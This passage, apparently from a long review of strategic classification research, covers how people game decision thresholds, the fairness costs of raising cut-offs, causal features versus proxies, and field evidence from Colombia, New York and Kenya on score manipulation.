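Hu and colleagues show that an institution can make things worse if it tries to close the gap by paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs. As described earlier, when a low-cost and a high-cost group face the same threshold, the best rule wrongly accepts only low-cost people and wrongly rejects only high-cost people. A subsidy lets high-cost people reach a higher threshold, so the institution can raise its threshold to keep out more unqualified low-cost people.

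In one of their examples, scores are spread evenly and the two groups are equally large. On a scale from 0 to 100, low-cost people are qualified from 40 and can raise their scores by 33 points. High-cost people are qualified from 30 and can raise theirs by 25. Their lower cut-off reflects the idea that past disadvantage has held down their scores. The payoffs in the table follow from these settings and equal the average value of acceptance minus spending.

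| | Threshold | Low-cost people wrongly accepted | High-cost people wrongly rejected | Payoff, low-cost group | Payoff, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can manipulate | 35 | 35 to 40 | 30 to 35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Manipulation, no subsidy | 64 | 31 to 40 | 30 to 39 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Institution pays 19% of high-cost group's costs | 73 | none | 30 to 42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The subsidy reduces the institution's errors but leaves both groups worse off, including the group that receives it. Even without the subsidy, both groups and the institution would prefer that nobody could manipulate.

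In another example, where costs rise less steeply at higher scores, the institution publishes a threshold of about 40 without a subsidy and classifies every high-cost person correctly. When it pays 44% of their costs, it raises the threshold to about 55 and wrongly rejects qualified high-cost people with scores from 30 to 35. A high-cost person with a score of 37 still gets in, but their cost rises from 0.27 to 0.87 despite the subsidy. Both groups can also lose when the institution counts wrong rejections as twice as bad as wrong acceptances, although the subsidy and the harm in that example are tiny.

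These examples prove that a subsidy can backfire, but not that it usually does. Hu and colleagues say an institution can prevent the harm by classifying people as it did before it offered the subsidy. The harm in these examples comes from the higher threshold, so a promise not to raise it would protect both groups.

### Credit scores of Black and white borrowers

Milli and colleagues illustrated the gap with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. They counted people as qualified if they did not fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. A score of 58 is a typical cut-off for prime-rate loans. The probability of repayment rose with the score, so a threshold on the score works like a threshold on that probability.

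Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers had lower scores than white borrowers, and at every score the share below it was at least as high for Black borrowers. The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount and calculated the social gap at every threshold from 0 to 100. The gap grew with the threshold at every cost they tried, and grew faster when points cost more. When they also assumed that points cost Black borrowers more, the gap grew faster still.

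The important empirical finding is the difference in scores among people who repaid. Given that difference and a fixed cost per point, the gap must grow as the threshold rises under the formula above, and the cost only sets its scale. The study shows that raising the threshold to counter manipulation adds more to the burden of creditworthy Black borrowers, but not how much more in practice, because it did not measure what borrowers pay to raise their scores or how many of them try.

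### Weak features

Braverman and Garg argue that a high social burden may not be caused by strategic classification. Suppose that 30% of people with a score of 40 are qualified, the threshold is 50 and each point costs 0.2. Acceptance would cost each of these qualified people 2, twice what it is worth. None of them would try, and the burden would be the same if the institution had never thought about manipulation. They are qualified, but their scores don't reflect it. One reason Braverman and Garg prefer the cost of strategy is that it excludes such people, who spend nothing.

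The objection applies to the total burden, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns the extra burden from raising a threshold above the non-strategic optimum. In the credit data, part of the gap in burden between Black and white borrowers would exist at any ordinary threshold because the score reflects their creditworthiness differently. A lender could calculate the part added by raising the threshold by subtracting the gap at its non-strategic optimum from the gap at the raised threshold. A lower threshold would address that part, and a better score would address the rest.

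The cost of strategy has the opposite weakness, because it falls when qualified people give up, as happens when the threshold rises from 55 to 60 in the normal example. An institution should therefore look at this cost together with the number of qualified people it rejects, as Braverman and Garg do in their measure of efficiency.

They also question whether higher manipulation costs are always a disadvantage. If each group has its own rule, and rules may be randomised, a group with higher costs does at least as well as an otherwise identical group with lower costs, because its chance of acceptance can rise more steeply around the cut-off without giving anyone a reason to manipulate. In the normal example, doubling the cost per point would cut the error of the best randomised rule of this kind from 5.0% to 2.5%, and nobody would spend anything on manipulation. The disadvantage that Milli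 and colleagues describe comes from applying one rule to both groups.

### People just within reach and just out of reach

A threshold can treat similar individuals unequally, as well as groups. In the normal example with a threshold of 55, a person at 50 spends effort equal to the full value of acceptance and gets in, while a person at 49.9 spends none and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that this happens at every fixed threshold that accepts some people and rejects others, provided that different features lead to sufficiently different scores. Both the effort and the decision jump exactly one budget below the threshold, so no limit on how differently a rule may treat similar people can hold there.

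These jumps nearly cancel out for the two people, because one spends 1 to get something worth 1 and the other spends nothing and gets nothing. The unfairness is greater if acceptance matters in ways that the model leaves out, as when a degree affects the rest of a person's life.

Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the threshold at random from a range, with a limit on how concentrated the draw may be. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 54 to 56, the chance of getting in rises steadily from 0 at a score of 49 to 1 at 51. The error rate rises from 0% to 2.0%. In their model, people respond to the threshold that was drawn, so the error rate is the average over the possible thresholds and can't be lower than the rate at the best one. The randomised rules described earlier, by contrast, discourage manipulation because people must respond before the draw. Under Zuo and Khalili's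 rule, two similar people have similar chances before the draw but may still get different results once the threshold is known.

They tested the method on credit scores drawn from the same kind of data that Milli and colleagues used. They measured unfairness by dividing the difference between two people's chances of acceptance by the distance between them, and taking the largest result for any pair. The strictest version of their method reduced this from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. Manipulation hardly mattered in this test, however, because with the costs they assumed, nobody would change their score by more than 0.1 units, while the thresholds had to be spread over at least 10 units.

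In a second test, they used 18,692 law students' records to predict who would pass the bar exam. People could move by up to one unit on the grade scale. Limiting how differently similar people could be treated lowered the F1 score substantially, from 0.680 to 0.587 with the loosest limit and to 0.545 with the strictest.

A promise to treat similar people alike can also invite manipulation. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that applicants then need only resemble someone who was accepted. A job candidate might copy the structure of a successful applicant's résumé, or a borrower might adjust a financial profile to match that of a friend who got a loan. Suppose the threshold is 55 and the institution promises to accept anyone within one point of an accepted person. Reaching 54 is then enough, so unqualified people with scores from 49 to 50 get in. If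 the promise also covers anyone within one point of people accepted this way, the effective threshold falls further. An institution that raises its threshold to compensate makes acceptance even harder for qualified people who have nobody to imitate.

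## When the response changes the person, not only the score

The results so far assume that people who respond to a rule end up no more qualified than before. In Podimata's example, opening extra credit cards and paying off debt can both raise a credit score, but only paying off debt makes someone more creditworthy. Researchers call a feature causal if changing it changes a person's true qualification, and a proxy if it is only correlated with that qualification. They often call changes to proxies "gaming" and changes to causal features "improvement".

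If a score is entirely causal, strategic and non-strategic accuracy don't conflict. In the 1-to-100 example with a budget of two steps, if anyone who raises their score to 50 really becomes qualified, a threshold of 50 makes no errors no matter who responds, because the people at 48 and 49 who move up are then qualified. Raising the threshold to 52 would remove their reason to improve.

### A threshold in between

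Most scores give only a probability of being qualified. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that this probability, $h(x)$, rises with the score $x$ and that this relationship stays the same after people respond. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 therefore becomes as likely to be qualified as people who already had 51. They also assume that each point upward takes the same effort and that moving down takes none.

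For a single score, they conclude that the most accurate threshold lies between the non-strategic optimum and the best threshold against pure manipulation. Suppose ten people, one at each score from 46 to 55, with a budget of two steps.

| Score | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being qualified | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 96% |

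The next table gives the expected number of wrong decisions.

| Threshold | Nobody responds | Everybody responds, qualifications stay fixed | Everybody responds, qualifications rise with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.69 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| 51 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| 52 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.39 |

The best threshold is 50 if nobody responds, 52 if responses are pure manipulation, and 51 if they make people more qualified. With one person per score, raising the threshold from $t$ to $t+1$ changes the expected number of errors by

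$$\big[h(t-B) + h(t) - 1\big] - B\,\big[h(t+1) - h(t)\big].$$

The first bracket covers the person at $t-B$, who can no longer get in. Accepting this person at $t$ was wrong with probability $1 - h(t)$, and rejecting them is wrong with probability $h(t-B)$. The second bracket covers the $B$ people who used to end up at $t$ and now reach $t+1$, where they are more likely to be qualified. Below the true cut-off, $h(t-B)$ and $h(t)$ are both less than one half, so raising the threshold always reduces errors. Raising it from 51 to 52 adds 0.2 errors through the first bracket and removes only 0.1 through the second.

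The upper limit needs a condition that is missing from the paper's proof. If the chance of being qualified jumps just above a score of 52, it is worth moving people past the jump. For example, if the chance is 61% at 51, 62% at 52, 95% at 53, 96% at 54 and 97% at 55, the best threshold is 53, although 52 is still the best against pure manipulation.

Another of their results helps a decision-maker who cannot estimate $h$ well enough to find the best threshold. They prove that if responses raise qualifications in this way, the best rule against pure manipulation, which sets a higher threshold, is at least as accurate as the non-strategic optimum. Under the non-strategic optimum, people who move up stop where the chance of being qualified is one half, so half of these acceptances are wrong. The higher threshold rejects these people, which is wrong less than half the time, and makes the people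 it accepts improve further.

Shrivastava and colleagues also trained classifiers on American census data about incomes, with simulated responses.

| Training | People who responded | Of these, became qualified | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Treats every response as manipulation | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
| Allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |

The middle method did not always beat ordinary training. On law school records, its error rate was 30.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training. This can happen because the theorem compares the best rules of each kind, not trained approximations to them. The simulation also drew people's new qualifications from an estimate of $h$, so it shows what a decision-maker gains if people improve as modeled, but not whether they do.

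That assumption is strong. In school admissions, it means that a family that buys 40 books in a week gives its child the same prospects as a family that has owned and read them for years. It holds if the score causes the qualification, but it can fail badly if something else, such as a household's interest in reading, causes both.

### Finding out what causes what

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing might make people better engineers, or better engineers might contribute more. The company could see the same correlation in either case, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

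One way to measure the improvement a rule causes is to subtract the average true label before people respond from the average after. By this definition, a rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative.

Checking whether a rule uses causal features doesn't establish which kind it is. In one of their examples, a feature $X$ raises the qualification $Y$, which in turn raises a proxy $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. People can also change $Z$ directly. Suppose raising $Z$ by one unit costs 0.625 on its own, but only 0.5 if $X$ also rises by half a unit, as when learning to program makes it easier to prepare for a coding test. People then raise both, and their qualification rises by half a unit even though the rule ignores $X$.

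Their main theorem shows that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out causes. Suppose a procedure could, for any population and any costs, find a rule that makes people improve or report that none exists. We could use it to learn whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions, by treating skill as the qualification and setting the costs so that people can change only their contributions. Contributions cause skill if the procedure finds a rule that raises skill, and skill causes contributions if it reports that no such rule exists. In general, records of past applicants are not enough to answer such questions, so they are also not enough to show which rule would make people improve.

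The theorem assumes that people can always raise an effect, on average, by changing its cause. It also concerns a procedure that works in every case, so a company that has learned from an experiment that a training course builds skill can reward the course without solving any wider problem. Miller and colleagues stress that causal analysis remains possible, but that incentive schemes designed without it are unlikely to succeed.

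They prove a similar result about costs. Milli and colleagues' theorem on social burden assumes that the more a move raises the chance of being qualified, the more it costs. If qualifications can change, a decision-maker has to know which features are causal to construct such a cost function.

### Making study pay better than cheating

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a grading scheme can get students to study. The teacher knows that studying is useful and cheating is not, but sees only the marks. Each student divides a fixed amount of effort between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. Studying raises both the test and homework marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

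Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to the test mark and 2 to the homework mark, while an hour of cheating on either one adds 3 points to that mark alone. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise either mark. But if the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

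If an hour of cheating adds 5 points, no weights work. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating on the test and 24 minutes of copying homework, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over to raise them further. In general, write $a$ for the points that an hour of studying adds to a mark and $b$ for the points that an hour of cheating adds to it. A teacher can get the student to spend all their effort on studying exactly when

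$$\frac{a_{\text{test}}}{b_{\text{test}}} + \frac{a_{\text{homework}}}{b_{\text{homework}}} \ge 1.$$

In the two cases above, the sum is 1.33 and 0.8.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any grading scheme in which better marks always help can produce a given division of effort, some weighted sum of the marks can too. The result assumes that students want the highest grade possible, so it does not carry over directly to a pass mark, where they can stop once they have passed. The teacher also has to know how much each kind of effort adds to the marks. Miller and colleagues point out that knowing which effort leads to improvement is causal knowledge.

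### Causal features when the budget is unknown

When people can manipulate their score without becoming more qualified, a larger manipulation budget than expected lets unqualified people in. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a rule based only on causal features can avoid this problem.

Suppose that whether an applicant repays a loan depends on their income score and on family support, which the lender cannot see. Applicants with support repay if their score is at least 50, and those without support repay if it is at least 53. A threshold of 53 then makes no errors if the budget is at least three points. Everyone from 50 to 52 moves up to 53, where applicants repay with or without support, and everyone the lender rejects has a score below 50 and would not repay. The threshold still makes no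 errors if the budget is 10, because anyone who reaches 53 will repay.

The general result covers several causal features. It requires that the hidden factor matters only in a limited range, that everyone in that range can leave it with bounded effort, and that raising a feature never helps some people while harming others. A rule that also uses a proxy can fail because people may spend their effort on the proxy and default anyway. In simulations with one causal feature and one proxy, the best classifier put less weight on the proxy as the budget grew, and eventually none. When people's budgets were larger than the designers had planned for, the classifier that used the proxy made errors and the causal one did not.

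A classifier that ignores proxies loses the information they carry about hidden factors. In the simulations, the best classifier still used the proxy when budgets were small. If the hidden factor matters at every score, a causal classifier trained on data from before people respond also makes errors. Góis and colleagues prove that its loss is still bounded, whereas the loss of a classifier that uses proxies can be arbitrarily large.

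They also ask whether applicants benefit when an institution starts to take their responses into account. They call incentives aligned if applicants' average payoff does not fall when the institution switches from the best rule for people who never respond to the best rule for people who do. If applicants care only about acceptance and costs, the change makes them worse off. They can gain if acceptance harms those who turn out to be unqualified, as when a borrower loses a house or a student fails a course.

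Suppose that in the loan example 60% of applicants have family support, there is one applicant at each score, and each can move up to three points at a cost of one third per point. A lender that ignores responses publishes a threshold of 50. The people from 47 to 49 move up to 50, and on average 2.4 of the six borrowers between 47 and 52 default. Raising the threshold to 53 denies loans to three of the six, leaves total spending unchanged and prevents all the defaults. Applicants therefore gain on average if a default costs them more than 3/2.4 = 1.25 times what the loan is worth. In one of Góis and colleagues' examples, a loss smaller than the value of acceptance is enough for applicants to gain.

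This alignment holds only on average. Of the three people the higher threshold excludes, an average of 1.8 would have raised their scores to 50 and repaid. The model also assumes that applicants ignore the risk of default when they decide how to respond. Applicants who considered this risk would sometimes stay away on their own, so the higher threshold would protect fewer of them.

### Accuracy through lower compliance

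An institution can also become more accurate by making people's behaviour worse. In Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), people decide whether to comply with a standard, then receive a noisy score that tends to be higher if they complied. Someone complies if the cost of complying is at most the value of the reward multiplied by how much complying raises the chance of getting it. The institution chooses which scores to reward, and counts a decision as correct if it rewards someone who complied or refuses someone who did not.

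Suppose an agency gives firms a high, middle or low score. Of the firms that comply, 40% get a high score and 60% a middle one. Of those that don't, 10% get a high score, 80% a middle one and 10% a low one. Suppose also that 30% of firms comply when the score makes no difference, and that many others are close to indifferent, so compliance reacts strongly to the rule.

| Rule | Firms that comply | Correct decisions |
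|---|---|---|
| Reward only high scores | 70% | 55% |
| Reward nobody | 30% | 70% |
| Reward only low scores | 10% | 81% |

Rewarding low scores gives firms a reason not to comply. Nearly all of them then break the standard, so the agency is usually right when it refuses a firm. It wrongly refuses every compliant firm, but there are few of them.

Penn and Patty prove that the best rule in their basic model is always a single threshold, but that it may reward scores below the threshold instead of above it. An agency that sets a separate rule for each group could therefore encourage compliance in one and discourage it in another, while pursuing accuracy in both. They give conditions on the designer's aims that prevent this, and contrast accuracy with aims such as keeping precision (the share of rewarded people who complied) above a minimum. If people can also cheat, by partly imitating compliance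 with less effort than complying takes, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores, or all scores except a middle band.

### People who want the right answer

Responses can also help a decision-maker when nobody's qualification changes, if people want a correct decision instead of a favourable one. Users of a recommendation system, for example, don't want it to recommend everything. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, call a task incentive-aligned if some classifier is at least as accurate after people respond as the best classifier is on their original features. Góis and colleagues use "alignment" differently, to mean that people gain when the institution anticipates their responses.

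Suppose a shop recommends a coat to users with a score of at least 50, and users can shift their scores by 5 points in either direction. Everyone close to 50 can get the recommendation they think is right. If these users judge their own taste correctly 90% of the time and the shop is right about only 70% of them, their shifts raise its accuracy for this group to 90%. The shop therefore has a reason to explain its rule, because users who understand it can correct its mistakes better. If users knew their own taste less well than the shop did, their shifts would lower its accuracy.

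Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a more elaborate version with 290 shoppers' real ratings of coats. Simulated shoppers adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions would fit coats they had already tried. When shoppers judged errors by the same formula as the system, a classifier trained to expect these adjustments improved on an ordinary one by 5.7% if each shopper had tried 12 coats and by 6.4% if each had tried 24. For two other kinds of shopper, the gain levelled off at about 3.8%.

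## Evidence from real cut-offs

Most of the responses described so far were simulated, and researchers chose how far people could move. At a real cut-off, researchers have to infer that distance from where people end up, or measure it by paying people to change what they do. The studies below did this with a poverty index in Colombia, school exams in New York and a phone app in Kenya.

### Counting the people who moved

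If people change their scores just enough to pass a threshold, more of them than expected end up at it and fewer than expected just below it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, researchers first estimate how many people would have had each score if the threshold had not mattered. They can do this by fitting a smooth curve to the counts further from the threshold, or by using data from a time or place where nobody had the means or motive to change their score.

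Suppose that 100 people would have had each score, that acceptance starts at 50, and that the researcher counts the following.

| Score | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Observed | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 200 | 100 |

The 100 extra people at 50 match the 100 missing from the scores below, so 100 people moved. The gaps also give the distances. Sixty people left 49, thirty left 48 and ten left 47. If everyone with a large enough budget moves, then 60% of people have a budget of at least one point, 30% of at least two and 10% of at least three. In general, the share of people with a budget of at least $d$ is

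$$P(B \ge d) = 1 - \frac{n(t-d)}{\hat n(t-d)},$$

where $n$ is the observed count at a score and $\hat n$ the expected one.

A decision-maker could use these shares to choose a threshold. If people who start at 50 or above are qualified, and moving doesn't change whether they are qualified, a threshold of 50 wrongly accepts 100 people. A threshold of 51 results in 80 errors, because it wrongly accepts 40 people and wrongly rejects 40 who are at 50 and don't respond. A threshold of 52 results in 120 errors. The best choice is therefore to raise the threshold by one point, even though some people can move three.

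The pile is less informative without the gaps because it gives only the average budget. Dividing the 100 extra people by the 100 expected at each score gives an average of one point. The average is the same whether everybody can move exactly one point or a tenth of people can move ten points and the rest can't move. In the first case, a threshold of 51 classifies everyone correctly. In the second, raising the threshold from 50 to 51 rejects 90 qualified people to keep out 10 unqualified ones.

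A pile also forms only if people can hit the threshold precisely. American credit scores show no pile at 620, which could mean that borrowers don't respond to the threshold or that they respond imprecisely. Counting people also cannot distinguish manipulation from improvement, because a student who studied to get from 48 to 50 leaves the same gap as one whose teacher added two marks.

### Officials and the poverty score in Colombia

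In the early 1990s the Colombian government began to direct more of its social spending to the poor and set up a Census of the Poor to identify them. Interviewers recorded details of each household's dwelling and circumstances, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. Households scoring below a threshold could get benefits such as health insurance, so manipulation meant lowering a score.

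Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that local politicians at first influenced only the timing of interviews, which became more numerous around local elections. Later, a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump coincided with the release of the formula to local officials and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. The 2009 version of the paper adds that direct manipulation gave some households lower scores than their circumstances justified, and that the jump was smaller in municipalities with more community organisations.

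This is good evidence that scores cluster at a threshold once somebody knows the rule. A natural quirk of the score is an unlikely explanation, because there was no such jump at the same threshold before officials had the formula. The manipulation was also large. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Camacho and Conover's finding that it was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

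This case fits the model less well in other respects. The scores were mostly changed by officials seeking votes, not by the households themselves, so the budget depends on the risk an official takes by cheating. Camacho and Conover used the number of community organisations in a municipality and the circulation of the main newspaper as rough measures of that risk, since watchful and informed residents make cheating riskier. Neither measure depends on how far a score is moved. If changing a record by ten points is no riskier than changing it by one, an official has no fixed budget $B$, and moving the threshold by any amount achieves little. Moving it would also exclude poor households in places where officials are honest.

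Households can also manipulate their own information. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding assets, and even borrowing children, before an interview. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia by Banerjee and colleagues, who added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. The question caused people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. That figure measures how many people lied about one feature, but a decision-maker setting a threshold would also need to know how far their overall scores moved.

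### Teachers and exam marks in New York

New York's Regents Examinations are high-school exit exams that teachers marked within their own schools for years. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) found that teachers systematically raised marks that fell just below important cut-offs. Reforms later ended the practice, so the researchers could compare these marks with ones that nobody had adjusted.

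Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 40% of the marks near the cut-offs, so most students just short of a pass got no help. This is closer to the earlier mixed population than to the basic model, in which everybody within reach of the cut-off moves. Raising the cut-off would therefore do more harm than good if marks were spread evenly around it. The reforms solved the problem by removing the opportunity to manipulate marks.

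Among students close to a cut-off, teachers were more likely to raise the marks of higher achievers. Some of these increases may have made the decision more accurate by correcting a noisy mark, as when a teacher knew that a good student had had a bad day. Counting marks near a cut-off cannot show how many increases did this.

In the 2019 published version of the study, Dee and colleagues report that an inflated mark raised a student's probability of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the probability of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. The adjustment didn't change what the student knew on the day of the exam, but the resulting decision changed what the student did next. The model used in most of this literature leaves out such effects because it doesn't cover what happens after acceptance.

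Low achievers gained more in total from the manipulation, because more of them had marks near the cut-offs. Dee and colleagues estimated that the gap in graduation rates between Black and white students would have been about 5% larger without it. A decision-maker who stops manipulation can therefore widen a gap between groups, even though manipulation requires nothing from the students.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

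Bunching reveals budgets at only one threshold and for one reward. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the cost of changing many behaviours in a field experiment, then tested rules built with and without that information. The 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number and timing of their calls and texts.

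The app imitated lenders in Kenya that decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Manipulation was already a problem for these lenders. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

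In the control weeks, participants got the same payment however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward or penalty for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by $x$ units costs a participant $\tfrac12 c x^2$ cents. Someone who gets $\beta$ cents per unit then gains most by changing the behaviour by $\beta/c$ units. So if a reward of one cent per call leads to two more calls, $c$ is 0.5.

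The table gives some of the estimates. The last column is calculated from them and was not part of the experiment. It gives the budget $B$ at a cut-off, which is the largest change worth making if acceptance were worth $5, found by solving $\tfrac12 c B^2 = 500$.

| Weekly behaviour | Estimated $c$ | Change for a reward of 1 cent each | Budget if acceptance is worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | 169 |
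| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 | 46 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 | 30 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.17 | 13 |

Behaviours that depend on other people are harder to change, and so are calls, which cost more than texts. Averages are harder still. According to the estimates, hardly any reward would get people to change the average length of their calls. If a lender counted texts, applicants could shift the count by more than a hundred, but they could shift the number of people who text them by only about 13.

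The budgets in the table extrapolate from rewards for single actions, and the individual estimates are uncertain. For example, a simple comparison of weeks with different rewards found 24.5 more texts for each cent offered, with a standard error of 16. The formula is still a reasonable approximation. Björkegren and colleagues report in the paper's 2026 appendix that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people responded less to penalties.

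Budgets also differed between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, which makes their budget about 1.4 times as large if the cost is quadratic. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from things the researchers did not observe.

### A standard rule against a robust one

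In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers compared a standard rule with a robust one. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a regression method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and assumed that people would go on using their phones as before. They designed the robust rule to allow for the changes they predicted from the estimated costs. Both rules used at most three behaviours.

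For income, the standard rule added 0.63 shillings for each call made, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The robust rule reduced the weight on texts sent to 0.11 and kept nearly the same weight on calls. It also replaced texts received with texts in the evening, which were harder to manipulate.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a rule. Those in the published condition saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn, while the others knew only the characteristic and the reward. The table combines results for eight characteristics, including income, marital status and reasoning test score. It gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid, giving large differences more weight.

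| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When nobody had a reason to manipulate, the robust rule did worse than the standard rule by 8 cents, or about 2%. When the rules were public, the robust rule's error was 51 cents, or 11%, lower than the standard rule's. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a hidden standard rule with a published robust one raised the error by only 9.3%, so the robust rule avoided more than half of the increase in error from publication.

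These figures also show when the robust rule is worth using. Suppose that some people behave as participants did in the control weeks and the rest as they did under a published rule. The robust rule has a lower average squared error once the second group makes up more than about 11% of the population. For the neural network that Geary and colleagues trained on credit data, the corresponding share was 72%. The trade-off between accuracy with and without manipulation was therefore mild in Kenya, partly because the phone data predicted people's characteristics only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation in income, so the robust rule had little accuracy to lose.

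Across all eight characteristics, the robust rule's advantage under publication is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference was small and could easily be noise. The overall advantage probably overstates the benefit for a typical characteristic, since Björkegren and colleagues chose the eight partly because the two rules for them differed enough to compare. Some participants had already practised changing the same behaviours when the researchers measured costs, which could have affected the results. Leaving those people out made little difference, with errors of $4.68 for the published standard rule and $4.11 for the robust one.

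Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was public. This supports the argument for secrecy in the short run, but the participants had about a week to respond, while the fraudster with the SIM cards had months.

The model of behaviour ranked the two rules correctly but greatly overestimated how much damage manipulation would do under the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, compared with an actual error of $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, and the actual error was $4.13. Jagadeesan and colleagues warned of a similar exaggeration when decision-makers assume that everybody responds perfectly.

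### From phone payments to cut-offs

The app paid people in proportion to their predicted score, so there was no threshold to stop at. Everyone had the same incentive to raise their score a little, wherever they started. If raising the score were equally hard for everyone, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the researchers could undo the effect by lowering the fixed part of the payment. This corresponds to raising a threshold by $B$.

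The remaining harm comes from differences between people, because a high score may belong to someone with a high income or to someone who is good at manipulating phone data. Evidence from Kenya supports this explanation. When Björkegren and colleagues left unobserved differences between people out of their model, it predicted the errors of published rules no better than a model in which nobody responded to the rules.

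The measured costs also show what a robust rule would do at a cut-off. If acceptance is worth $V$ and a rule gives behaviour $k$ a weight of $\beta_k$, the most that a person can add to their score is

$$\sqrt{2V\sum_k \frac{\beta_k^2}{c_k}}.$$

With the weights and costs for income, the manipulation budget, measured in points of predicted income, is about 2.1 times as large under the standard rule as under the robust one, as long as people have enough texts left to cut. So if a lender used the robust rule, fewer applicants would be close enough to its threshold to cross it by manipulating.

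An institution may not be able to run such an experiment, so the researchers used their cost estimates to simulate cheaper alternatives. They asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The costs implied by these guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. A rule for income built on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement predicted for a rule built on measured costs. For the reasoning test, the guesses brought no improvement, but measured costs brought hardly any either. Rough knowledge of costs can therefore be useful, despite the worst cases that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld constructed.

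Simpler precautions were less reliable. Excluding the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate also removes useful information, and in some cases it increased the predicted error. Retraining the standard rule on people's latest behaviour brought it close to the robust rule after about four rounds, but it then got worse. For the reasoning test, it ended up less accurate than it would have been without retraining.

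Unlike a study of bunching, the experiment can show whether the changes were manipulation, because the researchers recorded each person's income and other characteristics at the start. Making more calls for a week does not raise anyone's income. But the experiment's estimates of how hard features are to change don't cover changes that make people more qualified, such as paying off a debt.

Manipulation may also get easier as people gain experience, so measurements taken over a few months may overstate how hard it is. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study by Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile, in which more enforcement could teach vendors how the inspectors worked and so help them evade the ban.
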